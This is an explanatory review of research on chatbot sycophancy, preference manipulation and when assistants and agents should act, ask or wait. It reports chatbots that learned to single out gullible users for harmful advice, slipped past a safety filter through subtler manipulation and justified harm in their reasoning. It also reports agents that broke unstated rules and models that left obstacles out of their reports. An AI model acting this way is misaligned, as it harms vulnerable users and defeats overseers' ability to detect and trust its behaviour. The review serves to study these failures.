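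At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hard truths. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their worst ideas and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

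Suppose 98% of a chatbot's users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of bad advice. Giving everyone good advice would get 98% approval. The chatbot can reach 100% only by telling the two groups apart and harming the second with bad advice. A developer looking at average behaviour would see a chatbot that gives good advice 98% of the time.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several sets of instructions for the filter, and it often helped, but no version was reliable. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to misbehave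 from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models. With the safety examples mixed in, some models even scored better on these tests while still doing harm in the therapy setting. The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so reading the reasoning might not have exposed the problem either.

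The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to have weaknesses, so the experiments can't show how often real training produces manipulation. Williams and colleagues argue that their result requires only a small minority of real people to reward harmful replies, which is easy to believe. They got similar results with another family of models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. Developers of large chatbots also combine user feedback with many other signals, but the GPT-4o update showed that those signals can fail to counteract the influence of user feedback.

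### What flattery does to real users

Experiments with real people confirm that they like sycophantic advice and that it affects their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models sided with the user. They report that, overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

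The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In a related experiment with written dilemmas, people trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

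Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference they found may therefore come from the effect of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than a conversation with a neutral one did. The studies don't contradict each other, because blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right. But the harm from one flattering conversation may be smaller than Cheng and colleagues' study suggests.

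Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot were a little less satisfied with their real-world social interactions at the end than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their intellectual humility didn't change. The researchers' analysis suggests that participants found friends and family less satisfying because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as those people did. The effect is small, and the researchers had listed this measure in advance only as exploratory. In a separate test, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it mainly because it was easy to talk to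 and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often chatbots could distort people's judgement in ordinary use. It used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by agreeing that the government was persecuting her. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

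In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, the ones with this potential got more thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was much lower when people had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message it had written and then regretting it. Users seem to approve of harmful conversations unless they notice the harm. People choose whether to leave a rating, though, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better reply.

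A preference model can be a better guide than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, such as requests for a moral verdict, and had a preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. They had trained the model to favor honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. Choosing from more replies did not reduce the share of disempowering ones or raise it substantially, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage this kind of harm.

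Some newer chatbots have improved quickly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Eudaimonia*, tested 26 models released up to September 2026 on 969 opening messages taken or closely rewritten from real conversations. The test covers nine kinds of bad social behaviour, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and posing as a replacement for human company. xAI's Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. Three Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026 failed about 29% to 31%, and the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models about 60%. Across all the models, 54% of the checks for flattery found it. Huang and colleagues selected messages likely to provoke these failures, so the rates in everyday use are much lower. Giving models more time to reason didn't help, and some of the most capable models did worse than Grok-4.7.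 Developers can evidently reduce flattery, but making models more capable doesn't seem to be enough to reduce it.

### If help changes what a person wants

A developer who eliminated flattery would still have to decide what counts as help when the help changes people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. She may have decided that the rule was too strict, or the assistant may have talked her out of the diet after learning that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than nagging her does, and in both cases she ends up content.

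Carroll and colleagues, who include Dragan and Russell, extend the standard model to cover this. In an assistance game, $\theta$ stands for what the person wants and stays the same throughout. Here it can change at every step, and the system's action can affect how:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The system still adds up rewards over $H$ steps, but someone has to decide which $\theta$ judges each step. Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the reward for step $t$ as judged by preferences $\theta$. Three natural choices are the person as she is at that moment, as she was at the start, and as she will be at the end:

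$$\sum_t r_t(\theta_t) \qquad \sum_t r_t(\theta_0) \qquad \sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$$

Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea, so the first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100. Showing him nothing is worth 0. If the system scores each step by his preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. If it uses his final preferences, a single step is enough to justify converting him. If it uses his initial preferences, it won't convert him if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.

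Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a fault in each:

| Whose preferences count | Why they might | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | She is the one living through it | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can change her first and collect her approval afterwards |
| Those she started with | There seems to be no point in changing her | Old wishes get locked in and may make her later self miserable |
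| Those she would have developed without the AI | She can still grow | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | This rules out influence | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her present ones, looking only one step ahead | The system can't plan to change her | Quick tricks still pay, and the system is less capable |
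| One set that somebody has judged correct | It settles the matter | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her into someone who rejects it |
| All of them, with a veto for each | No version of her is worse off | Often only doing nothing passes |

The fault in relying on her original wishes is the least obvious. The researchers adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though he is unhappy throughout. The assistant has no incentive to change his preferences, but achieving that ambition changes them anyway.

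A system that looks only one step ahead can fall into tricks like clickbait, which gets a click now but loses trust later. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But longer planning also makes slow persuasion worthwhile. They consider a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, where a person who changes can't change back. They prove that in this case, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will always change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person is easier to satisfy in the long run.

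The last answer in the table is their own proposal. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person that could come about considers it at least as good as having no AI:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by preferences $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. A maths tutor would pass if the bored pupil didn't mind the lessons and the keen pupil she might become was glad of them. Conspiracy theories fail because the original Bob objects to them. A therapist's help could also fail, if the patient at her worst objects to it.

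Ordinary chatbot training comes closest to using the rater's final preferences, because she reads the whole reply before judging it and the reply can change her standards. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is one way to understand sycophancy, since flattery and false confidence can both win over a rater.

Their examples are tiny, and each one shows only that a rule can fail somewhere. A rule that fails for Bob might work well for a cooking assistant. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because parents, teachers and friends change people all the time, mostly in acceptable ways, without a theory of whose preferences count. I think this is right, but designers still have to make a judgement for each product. More data about the user can't replace that judgement, because even a complete record of what she wants at every moment wouldn't show which moment should count.

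### A better model of a person is a better tool for manipulating her

Dragan argues that machines need models of people, but a system that can predict which explanation will help someone understand can also predict which one will make them give in. The car that edged into a driver's lane used its model of her to change what she did. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in controlled debates when it had personal information to tailor its arguments.

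Carroll and colleagues reply that leaving influence out of the model does more harm than good. Systems that work with people will affect what those people want, whether or not anyone intends it, and a designer who ignores this can't prevent it. They add that deliberate manipulation is already easy, because a company can reward a system for getting people to buy something. Avoiding unintended influence is much harder and requires a model of how people change.

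The experiments by Williams and colleagues support this reply. Their chatbot learned to recognise gullible people because doing so raised its ratings, although nobody had given it a model of them. A developer who refuses to build human models may therefore get one anyway, inside the network. But the reply is less convincing about companies than about researchers. A firm that earns money from attention could use a good model of how people change to capture more attention, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that commercial incentives will often conflict with users' well-being.

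Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, propose using better models of people to remedy sycophancy. One network would suggest replies, and another would predict how each would affect the user's dealings with other people, such as whether an apology she has drafted would make her friend defensive. The system would then choose the reply most likely to help her, even if she would prefer praise. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and Compton and Nagendran warn that the system could criticise people too much or misjudge other cultures' ways of talking. The same predictions could also help someone write an apology that gets her forgiven without changing anything, so whether the system helps or manipulates depends on what it is rewarded for.

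Williams and colleagues point out that a paid rater is usually harder for a chatbot to exploit than a user, because the chatbot knows nothing about the rater. A developer could therefore let a chatbot use what it knows about a person to help them, but train it only on ratings from people it knows nothing about. Flattery that works on nearly everyone would still raise its ratings, but finding the 2% of users who reward it for harming them no longer would.

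## Programming assistants that must act, ask or wait

A programming assistant that runs alongside a developer has to work out whether she wants help, whereas a chatbot answers people who have already decided to consult it. If a test fails, and she scrolls through the same file twice and stops typing, the assistant could fix the bug, ask whether she wants it fixed, or leave her to think.

Long before language models could write code, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out a rule for when a program should act, ask or wait, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative program, either the person or the program can take the next step.

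### The rule in numbers

The program first estimates the probability $p$ that the person wants a particular kind of help, given what she has just been doing. The expected value of giving it is

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\;u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\;u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

where $u$ is how good each outcome is for her. Waiting and asking have formulas of the same form, and the program picks whichever option comes out highest.

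Suppose wanted help is worth 10 points, unwanted help costs 5, and waiting is worth 0. A question costs 1 point and settles the matter, so the program then helps only if she says yes. The three options are worth

$$\text{wait} = 0 \qquad \text{ask} = 10p - 1 \qquad \text{act} = 10p - 5(1-p)$$

Asking is better than waiting when $p$ is above 10%, and acting is better than asking when $p$ is above 80%. If $p$ is 50%, acting is worth 2.5 points and asking is worth 4.

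These thresholds depend on what the person is doing. If she is concentrating hard, so that an unwanted fix loses 20 points, the assistant should be 95% sure she wants the fix before it acts. If questions annoy her enough that each one subtracts 4 points, asking is never the best option. The assistant should then wait if the chance that she wants the fix is below one in three, and act if it is higher. REVOIR makes much the same comparison when it chooses between asking a question and answering immediately.

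Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that read email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, to estimate whether the reader would want to make an appointment. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, because a correct rough result saves more work than a precise one the user has to undo. It also waited longer before offering help with a long message, since people took longer to read those before turning to their calendars. Horvitz doesn't report a trial of whether LookOut saved anyone time.

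### What Microsoft left out of the Office Assistant

The rule grew out of Lumière, a Microsoft project that began in 1993 and tried to infer what users of office software needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team first tested whether people could do this. Excel experts watched a user's screen from a separate room and typed advice. They could often work out the user's goal, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood only after long confusion.

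Bad advice did more damage than one might expect. The users knew that the help system was experimental, but they still took its suggestions seriously and tried out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as evidence that they had guessed right, although their own advice had caused it, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts offered less advice, broke it into small steps, and began it with "if you are trying to".

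The prototype for Excel looked for similar clues, such as a user hunting through several menus, undoing a command, or pausing after a burst of activity. From these it estimated which of about 40 problems she had and, separately, how likely she was to want help at that moment. It offered help only when that likelihood passed a threshold, which she could adjust with a slider. The offer appeared in a small window that didn't interrupt her typing, and it disappeared with a short apology if she ignored it.

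Microsoft released the Office Assistant, which most people remember as an animated paper clip, in January 1997 as part of Office 97. It covered far more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application. But it had no lasting profile of the user or estimate of her skill. It used only her most recent actions, and not even those if she typed a question.

Microsoft also left out the part of Lumière that decided when to interrupt. The part of the Assistant based on Lumière answered only when the user asked for help, and simple rules made the character appear with tips. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the researchers worried this plan would distract people. The paper clip did become notorious for interrupting, which fits his diagnosis, but he is not a neutral witness, and nobody knows whether the public would have liked the full version better.

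### Facts that arrive one at a time

A language model can infer much more from a sentence than Lumière could from mouse movements. But models tend to act on the user's first message even when it leaves out facts that would change the answer.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and their colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when they receive an instruction in pieces. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, including requests for Python functions and database queries, and split each one into short pieces. A model received either the whole instruction at once or one piece per turn from a simulated user. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. His pile therefore grows by 12 an hour, and he needs five hours. A model that learns about the melting last may already have answered three hours.

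All 15 models did worse when the facts arrived piecemeal, with an average drop of 39%. When models got all the pieces together as a bulleted list, they did about 95% as well as with the original wording, so splitting the instruction doesn't by itself explain the drop. Extra reasoning didn't help. The two reasoning models wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

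Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The researchers ran every conversation ten times. The models' best runs were only about 16% worse than with full instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A user who got a poor answer might therefore have got a good one by starting again.

In Horvitz's terms, the models acted when they should have asked or waited. A wrong guess stays in the conversation even if the user corrects it, and the model rereads it before every later reply. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave the facts piece by piece, and 76.6 when the user also repeated all of them in a final message. It scored 90.9 when it got the same list with no conversation before it, so the earlier conversation probably caused most of the remaining 14-point loss.

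*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) took finished conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Results on requests to call other programs improved for all five models, but results on requests to write code got worse for four of the five, presumably because an early draft of a program often contains work worth keeping. A programming assistant therefore can't rely on forgetting everything it has written.

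Newer models still do worse when instructions arrive piecemeal, but their scores drop less. Li and colleagues found that piecemeal instructions lowered average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it had full instructions, but its score fell more than GPT-5.6 Luna's.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes part of the drop in performance to the test, because its simulated users never object when a model assumes something false, as many real users would. Laban and Hayashi think their test is too easy, since their simulated user eventually supplies every fact and a real one may not. Both points seem right, but for different users. A developer who reads every reply closely will catch a false assumption, but one who is away from the computer won't. *Intent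 Mismatch* also argues that the models struggle mainly because they misinterpret what users mean, rather than because they lack ability. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intentions clearer recovered much of the lost performance. This is good evidence for Dragan's view that a helper needs a model of the person, in this case a model of how that person talks.

### Training models to hold back

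Chatbots probably answer prematurely in part because of how developers train them. If raters judge each reply by itself, a guess that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 on average, while a question scores zero because it doesn't answer anything. But asking the question is better if it leads to an answer that is right 90% of the time.

*CollabLLM*, a training method that researchers at Stanford and Microsoft published in 2025, tries to reward models for asking questions. For each possible reply, the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward depends on how the conversation turns out. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The method is limited by its reliance on simulated users, which tend to be more cooperative than patients or clients.

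*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a simpler approach that uses the model as its own teacher. The model learns to wait while facts are still arriving, then answer as it would have if it had received them all at once. In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this largely closed the gap that Laban and Hayashi measured, but one of the smallest got worse at answering complete requests.

So the fault looks fixable, at least in small models and on short tasks. But in these conversations the user eventually supplies every missing fact, so the model only has to wait. Many requests stay incomplete unless the assistant asks for what is missing.

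### Agents that finish the wrong job

The risk is greater when the assistant is an *agent*, a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder, from two existing benchmarks, and gave agents either complete instructions or versions with something vague or missing. They ran five models, each with four *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with its tools and keeps track of its work. These are the average results for complete instructions and for the versions with something missing:

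| What the instructions left out | Agent finished the task | Agent finished it and broke no rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Where to find the inputs, or how to proceed | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| The rules, such as which files were off limits | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The last row is the most worrying because the work looks finished. A new employee who came across a file of passwords would probably check before using it, and the agents seldom did, though it is a little unfair to mark an agent down for breaking a rule that nobody told it. Huang and colleagues estimated that if the agents had received full answers to every question they asked, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. An agent can carry on without knowing the rules, so it has a less obvious reason to ask than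 when it has no goal.

Under Horvitz's rule, if the penalty for a violation is 100 points instead of 5, an agent should be 99% sure that an action is allowed before taking it without asking. Being able to open a file gives the agent much less certainty than that, so it is a mistake to treat access as permission.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions, but the lowest on average with incomplete ones. How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. With three of the harnesses, they asked in about one in ten incomplete tasks, and with the fourth, in more than one in four. Developers may therefore be able to get agents to ask more often without training a new model. The agents had only five minutes per task. They also never got a reply, so the experiment couldn't measure how well they would have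 used one.

The timing of an agent's questions also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three slightly older models 100 incomplete office tasks each and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came almost halfway through the work or later, when an answer could mean starting again.

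*Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that users can't answer every question, and that extra questions take up their time and clutter the conversation with material the agent can't use. In the worked example, at even odds, asking was worth 4 points and acting immediately was worth 2.5. If the user can answer only half the time, and the assistant otherwise has to act on its guess, asking is worth only 2.75. A client may know who should get a refund but not which database to use. The researchers therefore trained a model to ask about things that affect the result and that the user knows.

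### Do assistants make programmers faster?

If assistants often act on incomplete information, developers may spend the time they save on checking and correcting the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how AI affected developers' speed in a randomised trial from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). Experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew, and the trial randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

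That result is now dated. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people who benefited most from AI were avoiding the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. It is now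 redesigning the study.

The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match. One simple explanation is that writing code is only part of the job. If coding made up 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, agreeing on it with other people and checking that the result is what they wanted. Some of the extra activity may also be longer code that does no more than before.

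### What a complete brief contains

A sceptic could reply that sufficiently capable models will close the gap by themselves. The evidence for rapid progress is very strong. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

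The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This sixteenfold improvement did not require giving the model a special theory of clients.

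A freelance project used as a test comes with a brief and the necessary files, so somebody has already decided what the client wants and what the finished work should include. A colleague on a running project often gets only a one-sentence request in passing. She has to find out the rest, and some of it may not be settled until the client sees a first version.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much a complete brief is worth. They built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request, and a project counted as a success only if the program passed every test. Two models did all the projects under three conditions:

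| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request and its files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers from a simulated client | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Knowing everything the client wanted raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate by 69 points, and asking questions achieved 43 points of that gain. Luna failed a quarter of the projects even with the complete requirements, so it was limited by ability as well as missing information. When nine models all had to ask for the requirements, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of the projects. The much weaker Luna did slightly better than that with a complete brief, although with only 100 projects the difference could be due to chance.

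The 6% probably exaggerates how helpless the agents were without a client. The tests required specific ways of starting the program and specific output formats, which an agent could hardly guess and a real client might not mind changing. However, the agents had instructions to ask about such details, and a second program checked the simulated client's answers before the agent saw them. In the real conversations behind the tasks, on average about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asks all its questions and then works alone would therefore rely on the client already knowing the answers.

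The same study contains the best evidence for the sceptic. After the questioning, Li and colleagues tested how well each agent understood what the client wanted, and the models that understood more tended to build more working programs (correlation 0.89). Every model misdescribed a few requirements that the client had fully explained. But stronger models generally understood clients better, and there's no obvious reason why this trend should stop.

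So greater capability will probably close much of the gap in projects where the agent knows it should ask and the client is there to answer. It is less likely to settle when to ask, because the right threshold depends on how much a mistake or an interruption would matter to this particular person today. A more capable agent can estimate that better, but it needs some model of the person to do so. This supports the weaker form of Dragan's thesis, which the cooking game also suggested.

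### What an assistant can leave unsaid

An assistant that decides to speak must also decide how much to say. A good colleague doesn't explain what her listener already knows. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether people can follow a machine that is equally brief.

In one experiment, 114 people watched 24 changing numbers for four simulated drones and had to click on any number that became dangerous. Before each 17-second scene, they read a briefing that covered some of the coming problems. One voice assistant announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other took the briefing into account. If a participant expected trouble with drone 3's battery, this assistant said only "battery low" and used the time it saved to describe something she didn't expect.

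People caught 85.8% of the problems with the second assistant, compared with 78.5% with the first. They could tell 95.3% of the time what the short alerts referred to, almost as often as with the full ones, and they didn't find the task more demanding. The advantage came mainly from scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems, in which detection rose from 74.5% to 86.0%. In the other scenes, the difference could have been due to chance.

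The second assistant used fewer words, but it also chose different problems and announced them at different times, so Das and colleagues can't attribute the whole gain to brevity. It also had an unusually good model of the person it was helping, because the researchers controlled what the briefings contained. An assistant on a software project would have to guess what a developer remembers from last week. People with the second assistant didn't have a reliably more accurate picture of the scene afterwards. That may not matter when a drone needs attention now, but a developer who takes over an agent's program has to understand it later.

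A brief message works only if the reader can fill in what it leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A developer can't fill in that kind of omission, because someone who receives a program that seems finished will probably assume that the file was there. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.
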